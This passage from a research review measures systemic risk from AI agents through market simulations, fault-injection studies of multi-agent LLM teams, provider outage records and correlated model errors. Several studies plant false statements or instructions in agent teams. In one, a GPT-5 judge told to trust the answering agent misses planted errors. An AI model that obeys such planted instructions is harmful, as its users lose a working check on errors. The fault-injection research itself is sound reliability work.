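Kohli states SLaR in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. An SLaR of 141 means that the agents push the index down by more than 1.41% in one five-day period in a hundred. SLaR is a value at risk rather than a CoVaR, because it doesn't assume that any member has failed. It grows with adoption, from 62 basis points when agents manage 1% of the market to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Another set of runs, with what appear to be the same settings, gave 195 at 5%, so small differences between results probably mean little.

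Kohli uses two sets of real market shares. Among consumer chatbots, the largest provider has 80.5% of usage and the next has 10.9%. Among businesses that pay for access to models, the shares of spending are 40%, 27%, 21% and 12%. Kohli also uses a hypothetical market with ten equal providers.

In the experiment closest to a conditional ranking, Kohli makes some agents too pessimistic for five days, as if they had read false news. Kohli runs each simulated economy with and without this shock, otherwise unchanged, and measures how much further the index falls with the shock.

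| Agents that receive the false signal | Largest extra fall in the index (basis points) |
|---|---|
| All agents, with consumer market shares | about 122 |
| Agents of the largest consumer provider (about 80% of agents) | 105 |
| Agents of the largest business provider (40%) | 67 |
| Agents of one of ten equal providers (10%) | 19 |

The last three rows each describe a different market, so they don't rank providers within a single market. But the damage clearly increases with the provider's market share, though less than proportionally. Each percentage point of share adds 1.9 basis points at the small provider and about 1.3 at the dominant one, as one would expect if extra selling has less and less effect on prices. The second-largest consumer provider, with a 10.9% share, would presumably score close to 19.

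In this model, providers differ only in their market share, so ranking them by simulated damage gives the same order as ranking them by size. A real provider with few customers might deserve a higher rank if its customers trade more aggressively or it takes longer to notice errors. The figures are also averages over four runs, and estimating CoVaR would require many more runs for each provider.

### Heavy selling when no provider fails

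Market share looks much less useful in another of Kohli's tests. Kohli simulated 240 economies for five years each, with randomly chosen settings that included the number and size of providers, the agents' share of the market and the agents' risk rules. Kohli measured several possible warning signs in the first half of each run and used them to forecast SLaR in the second, fitting the forecasts on 160 economies and testing them on the other 80.

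| Warning sign | R² on the 80 test economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Volatility of the agents' total trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the agents' views | 0.12 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an R² of 0 means one that does no better than always guessing the average. Knowing how concentrated the providers were therefore did not improve the forecast.

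Kohli explains that an agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells others to buy it. If millions of agents hold the same opinion, they distort the prices of individual shares but cause little net selling across the market. The whole market falls when risk rules make agents cut all their holdings at the same time, and those rules react to the same volatility whichever provider an agent uses.

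The finding doesn't contradict the false-news experiment. The 240 economies contained no false news or provider failures, so a provider's size couldn't matter in the way it did when Kohli made one provider's agents pessimistic. Market share is still relevant to ranking providers by the damage their failure would cause, but agents' trading is more useful for forecasting how much they will sell in an ordinary market panic.

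The fragility index combines how much agents trade with how easily their trading moves prices:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

σ is the daily volatility of the index, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trading, as a fraction of normal volume. κ captures the feedback when selling lowers prices and lower prices cause more selling. κ was small, and leaving it out didn't change the R² of 0.56.

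The index had an advantage in this test because it contains the same square-root rule that moves prices in the simulation. Even with this advantage, its average error was 39 basis points, compared with a median SLaR of 87 basis points. It could forecast less accurately if real markets respond differently.

The index also measures the risk from all agents together, so it doesn't rank them. Recalculating it without each provider's customers in turn might produce a ranking, but Kohli doesn't try this. The inputs are totals, which investment platforms could supply without revealing individual clients' trades.

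Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added to the market. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 858 basis points. In 2008, they would have made the low 148 basis points shallower by selling early and starting to buy again before the bottom. The same agents can therefore look dangerous or mildly helpful, depending on how fast the market falls.

### Whether more providers would make agents safer

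Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only preventing a shared fault or cutting the shared dependence helps, because the fault keeps a fleet's risk from falling below a certain level. Kohli, however, argues that moving agents to other providers doesn't reduce market-wide selling and that prevention should focus on the risk rules. When Kohli replaced the consumer market shares with ten equal providers, SLaR changed by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%.

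The two papers mostly address different failures. Nagaraj and Lee have in mind a fault that reaches every agent built on the same model, such as an outage or a systematic error. Kohli's SLaR covers selling by agents that work as designed. For the first kind of failure, Kohli's own results support having more providers, since false news lowers the index by 105 basis points when it hits the dominant provider and by 19 when it hits one of ten equal providers.

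How much adding providers would help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each provider has a fault that stops all its agents on about 1% of days. The table shows the average share of agents that stop on the worst 1% of days. In the middle column, providers fail independently. In the right column, each provider has a 0.5% chance each day of a fault of its own, and there is a 0.5% chance each day of a fault that affects all providers.

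| Number of equal providers | Providers fail independently | About half of each provider's faults strike everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 75% |
| 10 | 14% | 56% |

The expected loss is about 1% of agents in every case. Using more providers makes the worst days less severe but partial outages more common. When providers share half their faults, even an unlimited number of them can't bring the figure below 50%.

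There is some evidence that models from different companies have a lot in common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market with language models as traders. More capable models behaved more alike in ways that didn't correct prices. Shared reasoning improved prices when the information was accurate but was harmful when the information was false.

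Kohli takes from Ross and colleagues an estimate that 48% of the variance in a model's views is common to all models. This limits how many independent opinions a large group of agents can hold:

independent opinions = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the 40% of variance that is specific to each client, ρ is the 48% that all models share, and H is the sum of the squared market shares. With consumer market shares, millions of agents amount to about 2.0 independent investors. With business shares the figure is 2.7, and adding more providers cannot raise it above 3.5.

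That estimate concerns opinions about shares, so it shouldn't be applied to outages. Two companies' models may misread the same news in the same way, but one will usually stay up when the other goes down, unless both depend on the same cloud service. A second provider therefore probably protects better against outages than against shared mistakes.

For market-wide selling, Kohli found several changes to the agents' rules that worked better than adding providers:

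| Change | Effect on SLaR |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' total trading on days of heavy trading | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| All three changes to the rules | −63% |

The three rule changes also reduced the fall caused by false news at every provider from 122 to 64 basis points, so they help with one kind of fault that adding providers can't address.

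In the full simulation, slower trading reduced SLaR by 19% when every agent had a volatility target and by 34% when every agent had a drawdown control. A reader might expect the reverse from Kohli's simplified theory, in which slower trading calms agents with volatility targets but does little for those with drawdown controls. Different settings reduced SLaR by 65% for volatility targets. Kohli attributes this to volatility that the agents didn't cause, which the simplified theory leaves out. A simulation can reveal such interactions between rules, even though it can't establish that the rules are right.

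The results depend heavily on some of Kohli's rules. In one version, other investors become less willing to buy when markets are turbulent, which increases the impact of agents' trades. SLaR was 247 basis points when this effect could at most double the impact, but when it could triple it, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of the three economies. Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas and aren't language models, and no investors in the simulation try to profit by trading against them. Such investors could soften the falls, or make them worse by selling first. Data on how real agents trade would help to choose between these versions, but as Kohli says, such data don't yet exist at scale.

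## Experiments that make one agent fail

Unlike Kohli's simulated agents, language models can respond to a mistake in ways that nobody programmed. Researchers study real teams of language models by fault injection, in which they introduce an error or an outage at a chosen point, let the team run, and record what follows. This measures the effect of an intervention directly, so it avoids the reversals that can occur when a ranking relies on observed failures.

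### An error at the manager or at a worker

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave one agent a false statement and counted how many agents then relied on it. They used six popular frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents per team. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents form a chain, and each builds on earlier agents' work. In AutoGen and CAMEL, the agents share one conversation. In CrewAI and LangGraph, they form a star, in which a manager hands out tasks and the workers communicate only with the manager.

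The false statement was an outdated notice about where to find some data. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it did not count as having adopted it. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the error.

In the two star-shaped teams, Xie and colleagues also compared starting points:

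| Framework | Infection rate, error starts at the manager | Infection rate, error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The result matches the one for the stuck hub in the consensus network, where intervention also showed the hub to be far more dangerous than an edge agent. The workers' figures are surprisingly low, though. If they are average shares of a four-agent team, a worker that adopted the error without spreading it would already bring the share to 25%. So in many runs, even the worker that received the error apparently didn't use it. This may be because LangGraph's manager chooses which worker acts next, and a worker that never gets a turn can't spread anything.

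The damage also depends on how soon someone corrects the error. When Xie and colleagues corrected it at step 2, the team had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds by step 6.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of language-model agents were more reliable than teams of traditional agents in various network shapes. But a team can be more reliable than that baseline and still pass on most of its errors.

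### Whether the wiring predicts the most dangerous agent

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two rates. The adoption rate β is the probability that an agent with the error passes it to an agent that reads its output, in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the error. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, then:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

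The product runs over the agents whose output agent i reads, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them passes on the error. While few agents hold the error, it grows if:

β × ρ(A) > δ

The matrix A records which agents read which other agents, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which plays the same role as the eigenvalue in DebtRank. Xie and colleagues predict that the agent with the largest entry in the corresponding eigenvector is the most dangerous.

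They estimated the rates with teams of five agents, 20 trials per shape and a meaningless codeword in place of a false statement.

| Shape of the team | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Share reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

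Recovery was close to zero for the meaningless codeword, which agents have no reason to reject. But recovery rates were also at most 0.02 when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false statements in real tasks.

The growth condition fails for the chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the team. The condition covers errors that circulate and build up, but not errors that pass down a line once.

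The eigenvector also needs a correction when messages flow one way. As Xie and colleagues define A, the eigenvector shows where an error ends up, so in a chain it picks out the last agent, whose mistakes reach nobody else. Reversing every arrow instead identifies the agent from which an error spreads furthest, which in a chain is the first. Exposure ΔCoVaR and ΔCoVaR differ in direction in the same way. In a star whose links run both ways, reversing the arrows does not change the eigenvector.

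In the star-shaped teams, the eigenvector correctly ranks the manager first. But in a team of four, the manager's entry is only 1.7 times a worker's, while the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. The full model does no better, since with the rates fitted for the star, it predicts that an error starting at a worker will reach about 88% of a four-agent team within three rounds.

This is a weak test of the eigenvector, because counting each agent's links would also put the manager first. A better test would use a larger team in which the agent with the most links isn't the one with the largest eigenvector entry. How far an error spreads also depends on much besides wiring. In a separate test on full tasks, a planted false claim reached the final output in 99.7% of LangGraph runs but only 42% of CrewAI runs, although both teams are wired as stars.

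### Lost and damaged messages

An agent can also endanger a team when its work is good but fails to arrive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. They built three kinds of team in AutoGen:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and another agent makes the final decision.
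- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat team is the sequential team with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the final decision.

Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, the sequential team in 3.3%, and the hierarchical team in 3.2%.

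That gap depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affect the handover of the worker's evidence, the link that the flat team duplicates. For faults earlier in the process, the teams differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The table shows success rates on website administration tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
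|---|---|---|---|
| Request for action | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Losing a tool result often did little harm because the team could fetch another. In 110 such runs with the sequential and hierarchical teams, the team received a later result in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. So an agent's position matters less than whether the team can still get the same information elsewhere.

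The extra link helps only if the fault doesn't reach it too. In a follow-up, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when a fault corrupted only the main path and in none when the fault corrupted every path.

Among failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with parts missing.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, had found hierarchical teams the most resilient. When the researchers made agents introduce mistakes, the performance of these teams fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. The two studies use "hierarchical" for different structures. In Huang and colleagues' teams, one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor relies on a single worker.

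Researchers disagree about how the agents in MetaGPT are connected. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the framework as a shared message pool, while Xie and colleagues treat it as a chain. If every agent reads every other, the eigenvector gives them all the same score, but a chain has a clear first agent.

Liu and colleagues studied 2,220 records of team runs, 961 of them with injected faults. They found that chain-like teams tend to lose information between stages, while teams with a central agent tend to fail at checking the result. In the 851 ordinary records, each framework used only one team shape, so the framework rather than the shape could explain the difference. However, 408 runs in a single framework showed a broadly similar pattern. These results help diagnose a failure, but they don't measure how far a fault at one agent spreads.

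### Faults in instructions and in the model's replies

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 types of fault on three agent systems. Among the tasks a system solved without a fault, their robustness score is the share it still solved with one. They ran every system with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and with DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

MetaGPT's score fell to zero when the researchers planted errors and instructed agents to trust others unconditionally. It stayed above 93% when they repeated messages, sent them in circles or copied them to the wrong agents. Repeating a message removes no information, and MetaGPT filters out duplicates automatically, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues.

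In Table-Critic, a judge agent checks answers to questions about tables. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the agent that writes the answers, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the bad instruction, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors. A ranking of agents could therefore change when a company upgrades its model, even if the connections between agents stay the same.

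AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), instead alters the replies that agents receive from their model. Its 65 settings include errors, timeouts, and empty, shortened or garbled replies. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of HumanEval programming problems solved. All four models date from late 2025.

| Model | MapCoder (pipeline) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (evolutionary) |
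|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder does worst with all four models, but the ranking of the other systems depends on the model. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with the other three. The developers' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the systems rank in the same order whichever model they use.

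Zhou and colleagues also found that team design mattered more than the model. Switching to the flat team rescued 19–27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2–4.5%. They tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two fairly small Qwen models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models available.

### A score from injected faults

These experiments come close to a CoVaR-style ranking. An operator could produce one as follows:

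1. Run the team many times without a fault and take the 90% quantile of system loss.
2. Plant a fault at one agent, repeat the same tasks and take the 90% quantile again.
3. Subtract the fault-free quantile from the quantile with the fault.
4. Do the same for every other agent, with the same kind of fault.

In symbols:

score_i = Q90(loss with a fault at agent i) − Q90(loss with no fault)

Making one agent fail and comparing the team with a fault-free one gives a version of ΔCoVaR. The forced failure replaces the conditioning event, and the fault-free team replaces the median state. Like conditioning on "agent A is down", this measure doesn't account for how often each agent fails.

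The tools needed for these experiments exist. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and it stores matched records of normal and faulty runs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 controlled runs of five systems, with the same inputs for faulty and fault-free runs.

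The list of members should also include components that aren't agents. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied three models that read chemical safety pages and then took a majority vote. If the voting step fails with probability v and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the chance of a wrong result is at most:

v + (1 − v) × Φ

The whole system's failure rate can't fall below v, however good the models are. With v at 5%, the estimated rate is 8.3–10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2–12.6% of the middle model alone. A ranking based on tests of only the three models would leave out the voting step.

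None of these studies reports a 90% quantile of system loss. Tunctürk and colleagues observe that published performance is almost always an average. Xie and colleagues show a band for the middle half of runs in one chart. Zhou and colleagues give confidence intervals for averages, which don't show how bad the worst runs are. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per setting.

Average infection rates aren't enough to determine the missing quantiles. If the rates for LangGraph and CrewAI are average shares of a four-agent team, the manager's 90% quantile is 100% in both frameworks. A LangGraph worker's quantile could be anything from 0% to 75%. It can't be 100%, because the infection would have to reach all four agents in more than a tenth of runs, which would raise the average above the reported 9.7%. A CrewAI worker's quantile could be anything from 25% to 100%, so the worker might tie with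 the manager.

Such a tie could happen in a simple model where each link in a four-agent star has one chance to pass on the error, with probability β. The error reaches everyone only if all three links transmit it, which has probability β³ wherever it starts. If β is above 0.46, this probability is more than 10%, so the 90% quantile of agents reached is the whole team whether the error starts with the manager or a worker. At β = 0.5, the average number reached still differs, at 2.5 when the error starts with the manager and 2 when it starts with a worker, so it would be sensible to report the average next to the quantile.

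The score also depends on how loss is defined. If each run is a single task that either succeeds or fails, the quantile can only be 0 or 1. On its shopping tasks, CAMEL with GPT-5 fails 62% of the time without any fault, so the quantiles with and without the fault would both be 1 and every agent would score zero. Counting failures over a day's work avoids this. MetaGPT with GPT-5 solves 99% of its programming tasks normally and about 45% when Jia and colleagues plant false facts. If it did 100 tasks a day and they failed independently, the 90% quantile would be 2 failures without the fault and about 61 with it, so the score would be about 59.

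In that example the quantile is only slightly above the average of 55, so it adds little information. It would add much more if failures clustered, as they would if a false fact got into the team's shared records and spoiled a whole day's work. To measure this clustering, an experimenter would have to run whole days of work instead of separate tasks.

Estimating a quantile also takes more runs than estimating an average. With 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that all of them fall below the true 90% quantile. With 100 runs, a 95% confidence interval for that quantile stretches from the 84th to the 96th smallest loss. Testing a team of four this way would take 500 runs, 100 with each agent failing and 100 without faults. That seems feasible, given that Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000.

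### Small teams with known wiring

Xie and colleagues tested teams of three to five agents, too few to show whether an outbreak would stop after reaching only part of a large network. One person also controlled every agent and could plant a fault anywhere. A company can do this with its own claims pipeline, but it can't plant errors at a supplier or customer.

The experimenters knew, or at least chose, how their agents were connected. Liu and colleagues tried to infer a team's general shape from its message logs, which requires access to those logs. They were right for 94% of ordinary records, but only 76.5% in the set where every team used the same framework. The drop suggests that clues about the framework had made the task easier.

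The ranking can depend on which faults are injected, as the flat team's lead largely did. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) partly addresses this by drawing its faults from the mix of incidents found in 1,774 software repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If operators published how often each kind of fault occurs, analysts could weight injected faults in the same way.

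None of the experiments takes down a provider that several deployments share. The closest is the AgentChaos setting in which every model call fails. Scores then drop by up to 62 percentage points, and the differences between well-designed and badly designed teams disappear. But AgentChaos applies this setting to one team at a time. In a real outage, many organisations would lose their agents at once, and those with a backup might all send their requests to the same second provider.

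## Records of outages and shared errors in deployed AI

Companies that run language models list many of their outages on public status pages. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected these records for eight services from three companies, up to August 2024.

### How often services fail alone and together

ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of days and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on 7%, counting partial outages that affected only some users. The median incident lasted 1.3 hours for ChatGPT and 0.9 hours for Claude, but a few very long incidents raised the averages to 3.6 and 3.2 hours. At each company, 6–8% of incidents lasted more than a day. Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays, so they tended to happen when many people were working.

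Chu and colleagues also counted the days on which two services both had outages. They did not rank the services, but their counts allow a rough conditional ranking. The last column shows the average number of the other seven services that had an outage on days when the named service had one.

| Service | Days with an outage | Share of days | Average number of other services down |
|---|---|---|---|
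| Anthropic Console | 27 | 6.5% | 2.15 |
| Anthropic API | 25 | 6.0% | 2.08 |
| Claude | 29 | 6.9% | 2.07 |
| OpenAI Playground | 24 | 1.9% | 1.63 |
| DALL·E (OpenAI) | 23 | 4.1% | 1.52 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 63 | 11.2% | 1.10 |
| OpenAI API | 95 | 7.3% | 0.83 |
| Character.AI | 29 | 9.1% | 0.14 |

Console, a website where developers try out Anthropic's models, ranks first of the eight, but it is probably not the most dangerous. It ranks first because Anthropic's services usually failed together. The API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, was down on 83% of the days when Claude was down. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 58% of OpenAI's affected only one. The three Anthropic services therefore almost tie, like the clones in the mathematical examples.

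The ranking has other faults. It gives Console as much weight as ChatGPT, and it understates the score of OpenAI's API, whose records start in 2021, before most of the other services were reporting. It uses averages, because counts for pairs of services don't show how many services were down on the worst days. Somebody could calculate the quantiles from the data Chu and colleagues have published.

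They found no correlation between the outages of different companies and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. However, their counts show more overlap between the two main chatbots than independence would predict. ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of the days when Claude did (7 of 29), compared with 11% of all days. If their outages were independent, seven or more shared days would occur about 4% of the time. But both fail more often on weekdays, which makes shared days more likely. In the extreme case where neither ever failed at a weekend, that probability would rise to about 15%, so the overlap could well be chance.

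Anthropic and Character.AI both relied on Google's cloud, but they never had outages on the same day. Outage records may not reveal a shared supplier until that supplier fails.

Claude appears less reliable in more recent figures. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, the companies reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website over the 90 days to early September 2026, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. In Chu and colleagues' data, the averages were 99.66% and 99.84%. If the companies calculate uptime in the same way as the researchers, ChatGPT's downtime has hardly changed, while Claude's has nearly quadrupled.

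Reports from users show a similar trend. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises the company's study of 471 days to April 2026, which counts a day as highly disrupted if a service receives more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of this increase may come from Claude's growing number of users, since more users file more reports even if reliability stays the same.

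User reports of outages are the closest AI equivalent of the share prices used to estimate CoVaR for banks. They give a daily figure for each service, in the same unit, and they vary even on ordinary days, so they would work with quantile regression. But they count only complaints from people, so they can miss an agent that fails overnight when nobody is using it.

### Faults in shared infrastructure

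On 19 October 2025, a fault began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a hidden defect in the system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. Other AWS services that rely on DynamoDB failed too, including the one that starts new servers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the database had raised error rates for just under three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half. For much of the following day, customers had connection errors from the load balancers that spread traffic across servers. An analyst who conditioned on database failure and counted losses only while the database was failing would cover about a fifth of the event's duration.

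The AWS outage drew more than 315,000 user reports in the United States, and a fault nine days later in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, drew nearly 96,000. IEEE ComSoc presents both as examples of cloud failures that can spread to AI platforms. The totals don't show how much of the disruption was to AI services, because both clouds also serve many other kinds of customer.

Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, its system for detecting automated visitors failed. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, observed a significant share of the sites that depend on Cloudflare returning errors within minutes. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the affected services and explains that a change to database permissions had made a configuration file too large. OpenAI's models may have been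 working normally while users could not reach them. A list of an AI provider's suppliers limited to cloud and chip companies would have missed this risk.

The case that involves the most AI providers is also the hardest to explain. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations:

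- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue.
- OpenAI blamed a routing error, which began at 14:43 UTC.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them.

No public information confirms that the three failures had a common cause. Some coverage blamed them on an Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's outage history. Google posted no outage notice for Gemini.

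Anthropic's main incident ended at 16:16 UTC, so ChatGPT and Claude were both disrupted for about an hour and a half. If their outages were independent, the reported uptimes would imply only about 11 minutes of overlap a year. But OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime. If Anthropic does the same, and the mix of partial and major outages hasn't changed since Chu and colleagues measured it, the expected overlap is about an hour a year. The overlap between ChatGPT and Claude is therefore not strong evidence of a common cause. Grok's outage at around the same time makes coincidence less likely, especially since SpaceXAI's fault affected other companies.

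ΔCoVaR would treat the day as a joint failure in either case. The cause matters to a customer choosing a backup, but outsiders often can't find it. Only 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a later explanation.

Providers know more about their own failures than outsiders do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft services that run language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, the software that runs the model. If providers published the category of each incident, analysts could condition on each kind of failure separately. A wrong model setting would probably affect only one provider, while a power failure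 might affect several.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut the models down worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirms that every customer lost access. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

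This is close to a natural experiment. A government order is unrelated to customers' other problems, whereas heavy demand or a cloud outage may disrupt both a provider and its customers. An analyst could estimate the effect of an intervention by comparing companies that used the two models with similar companies that didn't, before and after 12 June.

Nobody appears to have published that comparison, or even a count of how many deployments stopped and which models their owners used instead. Two reported effects would not appear in a count of failed requests. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration in the cybersecurity and technology sectors, when such models were starting to change how companies find and fix software flaws. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes a longer-term effect,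 a signal to customers not to build their future on American AI.

The data probably exist, since companies that use several providers can log which model answers each request. But the result would understate the effect of losing all of Anthropic, because the order covered only two models and many customers could presumably fall back on its older ones. A second complication is that one possible substitute was also unavailable. Lee (2026) reported on 29 June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, was waiting for government approval. Two competing providers were therefore subject to the same authority, which a map of clouds and data centres would not show.

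Uptime figures can also miss the loss of a single model. Anthropic reported 99.4% uptime for Claude's website over the 90 days to early September, which included all 19 days of the withdrawal. If it had counted those days as downtime, the figure could not have exceeded 79%. The reported figure may be correct, because the website still worked with other models, but a customer whose agent needed Mythos 5 lost it for a fifth of the period.

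### When different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The earlier 60% figure came from 71 models. The researchers also studied 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

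They then estimated which features of a pair go with more agreement:

| Pair of models | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Added if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Agreement on wrong answers therefore rises with accuracy. Among the 71 models, this effect is about six times as large as the effect of coming from the same company. A customer who picks the two best models on the market, even from different suppliers, may get little diversity in their mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

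A less worrying explanation for part of this pattern is that the questions accurate models still get wrong may be the ones with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Models can also agree more often when they are wrong but share fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so they share a mistake on 9% of all questions. If two newer models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share a mistake on 4%. A measure that conditions on failure would rise even though the total risk of a shared mistake had fallen by more than half.

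*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that depends on both quantities. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose both models are wrong on 10 of 100 questions, giving the same answer on 8 of them, and only one is wrong on another 20. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 80%, while this one gives 8/30, or 27%. The second number is more useful to someone who knows that one model has failed and wants to know whether the other has failed with it.

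Newer tests also show many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

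Asking a model the same question several times may not reveal such errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again. But the sample was small, and in one comparison the agreement was not statistically significant.

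When AI systems share errors, they can cause harm that isn't visible in any single deployment. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Not all of this gap is harmful, because good models should agree that some applicants don't suit the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can be rejected by every employer, even though each employer's system appears to be working.

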